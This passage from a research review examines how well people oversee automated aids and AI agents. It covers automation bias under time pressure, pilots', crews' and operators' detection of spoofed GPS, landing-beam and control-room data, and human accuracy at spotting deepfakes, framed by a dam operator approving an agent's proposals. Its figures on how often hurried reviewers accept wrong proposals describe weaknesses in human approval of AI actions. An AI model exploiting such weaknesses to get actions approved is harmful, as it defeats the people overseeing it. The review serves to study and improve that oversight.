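| Time on screen | Final accuracy with the aid | Answers that people changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the aid was wrong |
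|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

The last column compares people's final answers with their first ones on the pairs that the aid got wrong. Accuracy on those pairs fell at every viewing time. It appears to have fallen further under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference because the aid made only two errors at each viewing time. Hua and colleagues had predicted that pressure would make people accept more of the aid's errors, and they report that the prediction failed.

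The clearer finding is that people changed their answers more often under time pressure, but this may not mean that pressure made them more willing to defer to the aid. Hua and colleagues point out that people who saw the faces for 2 seconds made worse first guesses, so they disagreed with an accurate aid more often and had more chances to switch.

Whether people switched to the aid's answer depended on how sure they were of their own, and hardly at all on whether the aid was right. Those who called their first answer a guess switched on 30% of pairs when the aid was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who felt definite switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. The comparison is rough because these percentages include pairs on which the person and the aid already agreed. People gave up a correct answer on 138 (18%) of the 774 occasions when the aid was wrong. Those 138 mistakes were 1.4%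 of all 10,062 decisions.

The faces had gone from the screen before people saw the aid's answer, so they could compare it only with their memory. The experiment therefore measured how far people defer when they can't check again. An operator who has only the agent's two-line summary is in much the same position, though one with a working camera and ten minutes to spare is better placed.

Hua and colleagues also report an earlier experiment with the same aim but easier faces. Its results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They suspected that people had done too well without help for the aid to make a difference, so they chose harder faces for the later experiment. That explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. Together, the two experiments suggest that time pressure increases reliance on the aid when a task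 is already hard, and perhaps not otherwise.

The pathology experiment tested deadlines with specialists. For half of the images, the specialists saw a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in 19 of 280 decisions (7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of time pressure. If the decisions are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about four, to 11%.

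When the experts did make this mistake, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence on severity is only suggestive, because there were just 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely within both. The evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure is stronger, because it comes from all 560 decisions. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

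Relying on the AI may have been sensible. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues cite similar results from searches of X-rays and luggage, where a reliable aid offset much of the effect of time pressure. A hurried person with a good machine should rely on it more, since time pressure worsens their own judgement but doesn't make the machine less accurate. Relying on it more becomes a problem when the emergency that shortens the deadline also damages the machine's information.

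Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a deadline with a financial penalty. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. Correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus. In one condition people also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

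The deadline slightly lowered accuracy, most strongly among people who saw a written explanation of the AI's advice, which ChatGPT could have produced for either verdict. Under the deadline, these people less often kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong and less often accepted its help when it was right. Haduong and Smith think that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But heavier reliance should have led people to accept more good advice too, so general carelessness explains the results at least as well.

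The deadline had this effect even though it left people enough time. They took about 30 seconds per review when nobody was timing them, but only about 20 when a visible clock gave them a 30-second limit. The financial penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

*Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that asked people for help, as an agent does at an approval gate. Thirty computing students watched it play Pac-Man, and about every 50 steps it asked them which way to go. In one round they had unlimited time to answer, and in the other the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. Eight of the 15 students who started with the time limit said afterwards that their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who started without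 it. Trust in the agent rose by a similar amount in both groups.

All the students played both rounds, so the order made the difference, and unhurried practice seems to have protected them. The experiment did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice. In the face experiment, the least confident people switched to the aid's answer most often, so losing confidence could plausibly make people defer more, but neither experiment tested that whole sequence. Rosbach and colleagues cite one older study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another in which they relied on it less.

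### Why laboratory error rates do not carry over

Researchers plant errors in the advice because an aid that erred once in a thousand cases would give them almost nothing to measure. The advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, four of the seven emissions tables and half of the hotel reviews. Hua and colleagues kept their aid close to the accuracy of a useful product, so they had only six errors to study.

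People who see frequent mistakes may become suspicious of a machine, so experiments with high error rates may understate how much people defer to one that rarely errs. The evidence on rare targets in the previous section suggests this. But the experiments may also overstate deference, because volunteers know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and professionals at work may try harder.

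The harm also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If reviewers accept half of all wrong proposals, an agent that is wrong 30% of the time will get 150 bad actions approved in every 1,000 proposals, and an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will get five. Even if the rarity of errors raised reviewers' acceptance of wrong proposals to 90%, the second agent would get only nine bad actions approved. The experiments give some evidence about this acceptance rate, but not about how often a particular agent will be wrong.

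Evidence from working hospitals favours AI more than the reader experiments do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that came to light between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. That rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI missed.

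One possible reason, hypothesized in the review, is that a radiologist can check a mark on a scan just by looking at the marked spot, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. By that reasoning, an agent's proposal to open a spillway is more like the diagnosis than the mark, unless the operator can easily see the water.

We also cannot assume that real systems err less than laboratory ones. The same review describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one alert at a time and could not have worked out these error rates from their own patients.

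### Experience, training, accountability and stress

Experience in the task offers the most consistent protection against wrong advice. It reduced the effect of wrong advice on breast scans and removed it in the small study of aneurysms. Pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. All these specialists could see the evidence and knew how to read it. A veteran dam engineer who sees only the agent's summary has no evidence to apply that skill to. Years in a job do not guarantee skill, either. Hua and colleagues note that many professionals who compare faces for a living do no better than novices, although highly trained facial examiners do better.

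Using AI may also weaken the skills of experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

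Knowing about AI protects reviewers less than knowing the task. Horowitz and Kahn found that a little knowledge of AI was associated with more automation bias. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the rest despite the course. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

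Rewards and penalties had little effect in these experiments. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and saw no meaningful improvement, and the 80-cent penalty for misjudging hotel reviews made people slower but no better. These stakes are much smaller than having to answer to an inquiry after a flood. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers in which the pressure of responsibility led to worse use of AI advice, but the survey asked managers what they would do and did not observe them. How real accountability affects people who approve an agent's actions remains largely unknown.

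In both the face and pathology experiments, people relied more on a machine when time was short. Neither experiment showed that they accepted its errors more often, but neither was large enough to rule that out. The time pressure was also mild compared with a crisis. The volunteers worked against a clock or saw a picture only briefly, with no competing alarms and nobody in danger.

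## Can operators tell when their instruments show false data?

People usually notice a problem if false instrument data contradict something else they can see, but they may notice late, and they tend to suspect a fault before an attack. In most experiments on automation bias, the machine gives bad advice but the reviewer sees a genuine scan or photograph. When the instruments themselves are false, reading them carefully leads to the wrong answer. Studies of false instruments have mostly used flight, ship and control-room simulators, with small samples. The largest had 61 participants, and the one in a nuclear control room had two.

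### False alarms in the cockpit

In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 airline pilots flew three short simulated flights. On each flight, false signals reached a different safety system. The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, but not which systems would be affected or when.

Thirty pilots each flew a normal approach to Birmingham in good weather. About 500 feet up, a false alarm warned that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots broke off the landing. The other ten landed with the alarm sounding, seven of them because they had identified it as false. When the alarm sounded again on the second approach, only one of the 20 who had broken off did so again, and 11 switched the warning system off.

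The 20 pilots who broke off the first landing may not have believed the alarm. They described their response as automatic. It was also sensible, because a second approach uses fuel and time, while ignoring a true warning could kill everyone on board.

Another flight tested the system that prevents mid-air collisions. It can order a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot must obey within seconds. Up to ten times during the flight, it reported an approaching aircraft that did not exist. Most pilots worked out that these aircraft were not real. Some noticed that the aircraft moved strangely or that air traffic control could not see them, and others pointed out that a pilot normally gets such an order once a year at most. Even so, all but one pilot obeyed every order while the system was fully on. After an average of between four and five orders, most pilots turned the system down so that it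 could only advise them. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had left it in that mode and 11 had switched it off.

The pilots recognised the false collision warnings but had no checklist for them, so they had to choose between repeated emergency manoeuvres and flying without protection from real aircraft. An attacker may therefore cause a pilot to miss a real warning even if the pilot recognises the false ones.

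### Displays that look normal

False data are harder to notice when they set off no alarm. On the third flight, a false version of the radio beam that guides landing aircraft led pilots towards the far end of the runway. Nothing on the instrument panel looked obviously wrong. Lights beside the runway, which do not depend on the beam, show whether an aircraft is too high, but the pilots could see them only after descending below the cloud at about 1,000 feet.

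Twenty-six of the 30 pilots broke off the landing, on average at 930 feet and just over a minute before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected by eye and landed. The pilots did well, but they depended on a view that came late. Some told Smith and colleagues that they would have struggled in poor visibility or if the false path had ended short of the runway.

A ship's crew out of sight of land has no landmarks to check its position against. In June 2013, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas and two of his students tested false GPS signals on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, the navigation system showed the yacht drifting slightly off course, and the crew steered to correct this. Each correction took the yacht further from its true route, until it was sailing parallel to that route and hundreds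 of metres away. No alarm sounded on the navigation equipment. The electronic chart showed a straight line, although the wake was visibly curved and Humphreys said everyone could feel the ship turn.

The captain and crew knew about the test, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*. But they did not know when it would take place, and Communications of the ACM reports that they blamed currents and crosswinds for the drift. This was one crew on one voyage, so we cannot estimate from it how often crews would be deceived.

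Blaming the current was reasonable, because currents push ships slowly off course and crews routinely correct for them. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, calculated that even the best combination of compass, speed measurements and a model of the ship's movement would not reliably reveal a subtle deception before the ship was in danger. Comparing radar echoes with the coastline and buoys on a chart works better. But the radar and chart often match poorly even when nothing is wrong, so many crews either don't make the comparison or don't trust it. A second GPS receiver doesn't help, because it picks up the same false signals. For similar reasons, the Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption* advises officers to treat GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese equivalents as a single source.

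Crews that trust their instruments can also overlook good evidence of an error. Bhatti and Humphreys recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit began estimating the ship's position from its compass and speed, but the crew did not notice, and the ship strayed 31 km off course. The crew mistook one buoy for another, ignored the absence of a second, and still trusted the displayed position when a lookout saw blue and white water ahead. Bridge systems now show the loss of a GPS signal more clearly, but a false signal would not trigger that warning because the receiver would still appear to be working.

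Intertanko's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), guidance from an association of tanker owners, warns that dependence on satellite positions has made officers worse at navigating without them. The size of the problem is uncertain. *Analysis of human reliability in detecting GPS spoofing on ECDIS* (2025) estimates the reliability of officers who use electronic charts in congested waters at 67%, but the estimate comes from a model that uses experts' ratings, not from observing whether officers detected false positions.

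### Two operators in a nuclear control room

False readings can also hide an emergency. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) cites the Stuxnet worm, which took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and made the control-room displays show normal operation. The paper's pilot study examined how operators might respond to a similar attack, using a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory.

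A crew of two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience completed ten scenarios over three days, according to the slides for a talk on the study, Adams's *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2019). In six scenarios the reactor was losing coolant. The displays were accurate in two of these, but in the other four some displays falsely showed normal conditions. The operators could still see other indicators and hear alarms, but they had no colleague elsewhere in the plant to ask.

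The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario, partly because the plant's automatic safety systems sometimes acted before the operators did. When discussing their decisions afterwards, the operators said that something had been wrong with the indicators in a few scenarios and joked that one "could be a cyber-attack". Adams and colleagues do not report how long the operators took to become suspicious, or how many of the false readings they noticed.

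The study had only one crew, so it cannot provide a detection rate. The comparison between true and false displays is also weak because the operators saw the true ones first, while they were still learning where to find things. They rated their workload about the same in both conditions.

More usefully, the operators in the study said that they spent the first day trying to diagnose each problem, then returned to their normal practice of following written procedures until the plant was stable and diagnosing the problem later. This can protect a plant even when nobody knows which reading is false. But operators choose a procedure partly from the displays, so false readings could lead them to the wrong one. Adams proposes testing this in later studies.

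### Checking against another view

In an experiment on drone supervision, volunteers had an independent way to check the map from the start. The 36 volunteers, aged 19 to 34, each completed two 18-minute sessions, supervising three simulated drones in one and six in the other. When an attack diverted a drone, the map showed a false position, but the drone's camera still showed the ground beneath it. A message told the volunteer that a particular drone might have been hijacked, and the volunteer had to compare the camera picture with the map to decide whether it had. Just under half of the messages were false alarms.

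Volunteers identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They had only a tutorial and some practice, and were also steering drones and counting road junctions. Even so, they judged at least 80% of the messages correctly in 65% of sessions. Twelve volunteers lost at least one drone. Volunteers who took longer to decide tended to be less accurate, perhaps because they took longest on the hard cases.

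The camera was most useful when it showed something easy to recognise. Volunteers relied mainly on distinctive road patterns and were right 86% of the time when they did. A camera over open water might have shown them nothing to compare with the map.

These results probably overstate how well people would detect attacks in practice. Volunteers learned from the messages when to check and which drone to look at, so they didn't have to become suspicious on their own. Real attacks would also be much rarer. If only one message in 100 were true and volunteers made errors at the same rates, fewer than 5% of the drones they judged hijacked would actually be hijacked.

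In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), thirty student pilots, from beginners to qualified instructors, had to spot false data without any message. Each flew three flights in a simulated light aircraft. The main display showed false distances and headings that led towards the wrong airport on one flight and the wrong runway on another. It also showed a false increase in speed on the second flight, and on the third the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

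The view from the window stayed accurate throughout, but bad weather made it useless on the second flight. A moving map on another screen showed the aircraft's real position because the simulator could not falsify it. Students could also check the engine instruments and a separate speed indicator.

The student pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond to the false data. Beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most advanced group 42. Durieux and colleagues report that this difference was highly significant, but their critical value fits a comparison of six measurements, not 30 pilots. More experienced students also handled the flights better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. The study does not report how many students noticed the false data overall.

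Some students flew in ways that would have been dangerous in a real aircraft. The researchers counted diving steeply to regain speed as one of these, and on the third flight the aircraft had never lost speed. A sudden change is easier to notice than a slow drift, but it can also lead the pilot to react before checking anything else.

### Knowing that an attack is possible

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), pilots thought they were taking part in a study of cockpit design. They had to fly towards a radio beacon near Munich and turn shortly before reaching it. For one group, the needle that points to the beacon swung round too early, as if the aircraft had already passed it. Pilots could check their position against other beacons or descend below the cloud and look.

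Each pilot flew the approach twice, once with a warning from air traffic control that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems and once without. The controller gave no details and then refused further radio contact. The other group received the same warning, but their instruments worked properly. The table shows how many of the 21 pilots turned in the right place.

| Beacon reading | With a warning | Without a warning |
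|---|---|---|
| False | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| True | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

True warnings seem to have helped some pilots and false ones to have led others into mistakes. In total, 15 of the 21 pilots turned correctly with a warning and 15 without. The warning's effect was not statistically significant within either group, and with so few pilots it could be due to chance. If we take the percentages at face value, a warning does more good than harm only when it is true at least about half the time, and few warnings of a rare attack would be that reliable.

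Gontar and colleagues tried to make the problem hard enough that about half the pilots would fail, so the 40% success rate without a warning should not be read as typical of pilots. Flying experience did not prevent the errors. The pilots who saw the false reading had flown about 6,100 hours on average, compared with about 950 in the other group.

Suspicion also took attention away from flying. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds from when the false reading began. Pilots with true readings and no warning spent 60% of that time looking at basic instruments, such as those showing speed and altitude. The share was 35% among pilots with a false reading and no warning, and 39% among those with a false warning but true readings.

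Briefing people before a task may work better than giving them an ambiguous warning during it. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) describes a simulated passage through the Istanbul Strait by 61 qualified seafarers. Some received a briefing about cyber-attacks beforehand, and the others received a routine one. When the ship's satellite position became false, those briefed about attacks were more suspicious, relied less on the main electronic display and checked other sources more often. A higher proportion of them also made a safe passage. However, the simulated voyage included an attack, so the study could not show whether the briefing would make seafarers distrust instruments that were working correctly.

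In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026), briefing eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers on the kinds of attack that might occur did not ensure that they could identify them. The controllers watched simulated traffic in which some aircraft reported false heights and speeds, stopped in mid-air, appeared twice or behaved oddly in other ways, and had to name the kind of attack. They earned up to 100 points for a quick, correct answer and lost up to 100 for a wrong answer or for none within eight minutes. The researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty and divided them by the number of attacks.

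All eight controllers had negative scores. They averaged −391 in one session and −199 in the next, after watching a video about how the attacks would look. Seven of the eight improved, but the study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the video or from practice. Hagl and colleagues do not report what share of attacks the controllers detected. Controllers lost at most 100 points for missing an attack, so an average of −391 suggests that they also made many wrong reports. They were also using an unfamiliar display and typing instructions that they would normally give by radio. One said that controllers could tell a pilot's error from an attack with the equipment they have at work.

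### Mistaking an attack for a fault

The student pilots all appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed, which was a reasonable guess. Airspeed indicators in real aircraft measure air pressure and do not use GPS, so a sudden reading of zero soon after take-off would more likely come from a blocked sensor than from a false satellite signal. Faults are also far more common than attacks, so a pilot who first suspects a fault will usually be right.

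Treating an attack as a fault often works well enough. Most of the airline pilots Smith and colleagues tested handled the false signals as malfunctions, and all of them kept the aircraft safe. Pilots who distrusted the landing beam could switch to satellite navigation, ask air traffic control to guide them in or land by eye, all without knowing why the beam was wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that crews should ultimately handle faults and attacks in much the same way. Some of the pilots worried that training for attacks could teach crews to ignore working systems.

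The difference between a fault and an attack matters when choosing what to trust next. Eight of the pilots who broke off the landing concluded that only the vertical part of the beam was wrong, and used the horizontal part for their next approach. They were right, but only because the researchers hadn't altered the horizontal part. When one part of a system breaks, the rest usually still works, but an attacker may have falsified the backup as well. An operator at the dam who thinks one water-level sensor has failed would naturally turn to the other, which the same intruder may control.

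## Can people tell when images, voices and messages are forged?

An operator at the dam who distrusts both water-level sensors might rely instead on a neighbour's phone call, a farmer's text message or a video of the reservoir on social media. Someone can forge all of these with AI tools, without access to the dam's network. Researchers call such forgeries synthetic media, or deepfakes when they convincingly imitate real people or events.

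On average, people who judge by eye and ear alone do little better than guessing. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, put their accuracy at 55.5% (confidence interval 49% to 62%), compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but these estimates are too uncertain to rank. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found that people were 56.1% accurate and correctly identified real faces more often than fake ones.

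Detection accuracy in individual experiments ranges from below 50% to above 85%. The quality of the forgeries and the way researchers chose them explain part of that spread.

### Political speeches in 2024

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked 501 people to judge 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were fake, with an actor providing the voice and software altering the politician's lips to match. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a full video. Participants knew that half were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

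Accuracy rose from 57% for transcripts to 64% for silent videos, 81% for sound alone and 86% for video with sound. People evidently relied more on how the politicians spoke than on what they said.

The advantage shrank when the fakes used a synthetic voice. For a second experiment, the researchers remade the fakes with 2023 software and gave some of them a synthetic voice modelled on the president's. People caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and they recognised 86% of the real videos. In a third experiment, where all the fakes had synthetic voices, accuracy on audio alone was 65%. These participants received no feedback, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

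These results are now mainly of historical interest because the software changed the lips and voice in existing footage, and current tools can generate the whole scene. The speakers were also two of the most familiar men in the world, while an operator may never have heard the voice of the person who calls about the reservoir.

### Faces and videos of strangers

People performed much worse with unfamiliar people. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. Half were photographs, and the rest came from StyleGAN2, an image generator from about 2020. The researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws.

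The students judged 67% of the real faces correctly but only 31% of the fake ones, for an overall accuracy of 49%. They tended to answer "real" for both kinds, and did so slightly more often for the fake faces. An operator with the same tendency would accept most genuine pictures, and so might seem to have good judgement until they were shown a forgery.

A second group of 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them manipulated, from a collection published in 2020. They correctly judged 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fake ones, or 63% overall. They too tended to answer "real", but unlike the first group, they had some ability to tell the two apart. Movement may have helped them, but the forgeries also came from different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement.

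### Recent forgeries

The best evidence that forgeries have become harder to spot comes from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. The fakes came from two existing collections and from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the existing collections but only 52.6% of the newer ones. They recognised about three quarters of the real clips in every set, so the drop cannot be explained by a greater willingness to call clips real.

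Volunteers' ability to spot fake clips varied widely by generator. They recognized as fake 76% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 47% of those from Veo 3.1 and 25% of those that LTX 2.3 had made from a still photograph. They also called 24% of genuine clips fake, so they suspected the LTX clips about as often as real footage.

In the earlier dam example, an alarm from one sensor multiplied the odds of an emergency by 99. By the same calculation, a volunteer's verdict that a clip was genuine should multiply the odds that it was genuine by about 1.6, or by about 3 for one of the older collections.

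Videos of everyday scenes gave similar results. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 Americans on silent clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants were right 62.5% of the time. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 87 people recognised 79% of videos that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. *SynthForensics* (2026) paired new synthetic videos with real ones, and viewers flagged the synthetic video as a possible fake 40% of the time.

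Results for still images conflict. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports 54% accuracy on Midjourney pictures and photographs that he had chosen to be difficult. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85% accuracy among 1,664 people who judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Many said they had looked for odd textures or a painted appearance. These portraits from 2025 were much easier to spot than the StyleGAN2 faces from 2020. A forger can make many pictures and send only the best, so the experiments with hand-picked fakes probably better indicate how well people would detect fakes in a deliberate attack.

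| Forgeries | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Overall accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces, about 2020 | 31% | 67% | 49% | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Manipulated videos, about 2020 | 50% | 75% | 63% | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Speeches with synthetic voices, 2023 | 72% | 86% | 79% | Groh and colleagues |
| Portraits, 2025 | – | – | 85% | Kim and Kim |
| Difficult images, by 2025 | – | – | 54% | Pavão |
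| Film, history and nature clips, 2025 | 57% | 64% | 60% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Everyday scenes, 2025 | – | – | 62.5% | Xue and colleagues |
| People speaking, 2025–26 | 53% | 76% | 64% | Shykula and colleagues |

Cloned voices are a particular problem on phone calls, where there is no picture to check. In the 2023 experiment described in *Warning*, people misjudged about a quarter of speech clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand hardly helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a later study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because listeners in the later study had to decide whose voice they heard. Their task was closer to that of an operator who thinks a neighbour is calling.

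The same report cites an experiment in which people chatted with the language model GPT-4o for five minutes and judged its messages to be human-written 77% of the time. Even if people could recognise AI writing, that would not tell them whether a message is true, because a farmer may use AI to write an honest warning and a forger can write a false one without it.

### When true material looks fake

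A reviewer can catch more forgeries by doubting everything, but will also reject more genuine material. Doubting everything lowers the reviewer's threshold for calling something forged without improving their ability to tell forged from genuine.

To test whether people become suspicious without being prompted, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people real and fake speeches and asked only what came to mind. People expressed suspicion of 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. With sound alone, they were hardly more suspicious of synthetic voices (13%) than of genuine ones (9%).

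Half of the participants first saw an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. They were then more suspicious of fakes by 7.4 percentage points, though this increase could have been due to chance. They were also more suspicious of real speeches by 6.3 points, which was statistically significant. If those effects held for 1,000 items, ten of them forged, showing people such a deepfake first would lead them to suspect about one more forgery and about 62 more genuine items.

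People may also assume that forgeries are more common than they are. Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes without telling participants. People who saw four fakes among 20 speeches recognised a smaller share of the real ones than people who saw 16 fakes. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers, who also did not know the proportion, tended to call about half of the clips real. People searching for rare targets usually make the opposite error and miss them. The results may differ because nobody told the participants in these two studies whether their answers were right. Someone who has just read about a wave of deepfakes could therefore reject a lot of real footage.

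Whether people tend to answer "real" or "AI" varies with the material and the viewer. Xue and colleagues found almost no bias either way. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards answering "AI", but their averages imply that people gave that answer only about 47% of the time. The bias appeared mainly with nature footage. People recognised only 48% of the real nature clips as real, which is discouraging for anyone who might have to judge a video of a flood.

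People who want to deny the truth can exploit this doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, traces the term "liar's dividend" to 2018, when researchers predicted that convincing deepfakes would also help people pass off real evidence as fake. It reports that Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group WITNESS, warned in 2021 that authoritarian governments could dismiss genuine phone footage of state violence this way.

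Within days of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026, people were sharing false material as real and wrongly flagging real images as false, the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* describes how accounts associated with the Iranian government shared an AI video of a burning high-rise, supposedly in Bahrain. The video was plausible because Iranian missiles really had hit buildings there. In March, Tuquero, who wrote *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated as false a claim that an "AI video" proved the Israeli prime minister was dead. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) show how the appearance of expertise can add to the confusion, using the example of an image that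 purported to be a heatmap analysis of a photo taken in Iran.

In an emergency, dismissing a true report may do more harm than believing a false one. If the neighbour's video shows water coming over the dam and the operator takes it for a hoax, the spillway stays shut. True emergencies may also look fake because they are so unusual. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, the real video that people most often misjudged showed Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, a conversation caught by an open microphone.

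### Time, emotion, confidence and experience

Little of this research tests people under a deadline. Shykula and colleagues let volunteers replay each clip up to ten times, and the median time was 6.5 seconds for correct answers and 8.7 seconds for wrong ones. People probably took longer over difficult clips, so the difference doesn't show that haste helps. Intelligence analysts who had as long as they wanted still misjudged more than a quarter of images.

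People are probably worse at spotting fakes when they look only briefly and are distracted. Alexios Mantzarlis, a misinformation researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, said that people scrolling online get only a quick impression, even of fakes they could recognise if they paused. Journalists are also short of time. According to EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, they have about 30 minutes after a story breaks before old and unrelated videos flood in. During the war between Israel and Iran that it covers, a team compared videos of strikes with damage visible in satellite images, so they didn't have to rely only on how the footage looked.

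There is little evidence on how emotion affects people's ability to detect forgeries. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that students in a less cheerful mood were slightly better at spotting fake videos, as were those who did well on puzzles that reward analytical thinking. Neither mood nor analytical thinking made a difference with still images of faces. The students described their mood after an ordinary online task, so the result is weak evidence of how frightened people would perform. The researchers cite earlier work linking stronger emotion, positive or negative, to worse detection of fake news.

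People's confidence only partly predicts how well they detect forgeries. Kim and Kim found that people who felt more confident about detecting AI portraits tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. Accuracy fell with age, more steeply on phones, and people using computers did slightly better overall. Xue and colleagues' participants expected to judge 62% of videos correctly and did so on average, although many individuals' estimates were far off. They also ranked themselves well above the middle of the population. More overconfident participants were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident, so an organisation shouldn't choose reviewers by how sure they sound.

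Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts in 2024. On average, the analysts correctly identified images as real or AI-generated 72% of the time, about the same as members of the public in earlier research. They mistook roughly a third of real photographs for AI-generated ones. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63%, compared with about 74% for both those with less than a year of experience and those with more, but each of these three groups had only about ten people.

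A 30-minute lesson raised the analysts' overall accuracy by nine percentage points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, although the confidence interval ran from near zero to 28 points. Earlier training on faces had helped people detect fakes but also made them more suspicious of real faces. Kamali and colleagues' lesson included real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove forgery. The test followed immediately, so we do not know how long the benefit lasted. We also do not know whether it would carry over to newer image generators.

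### Automatic detectors

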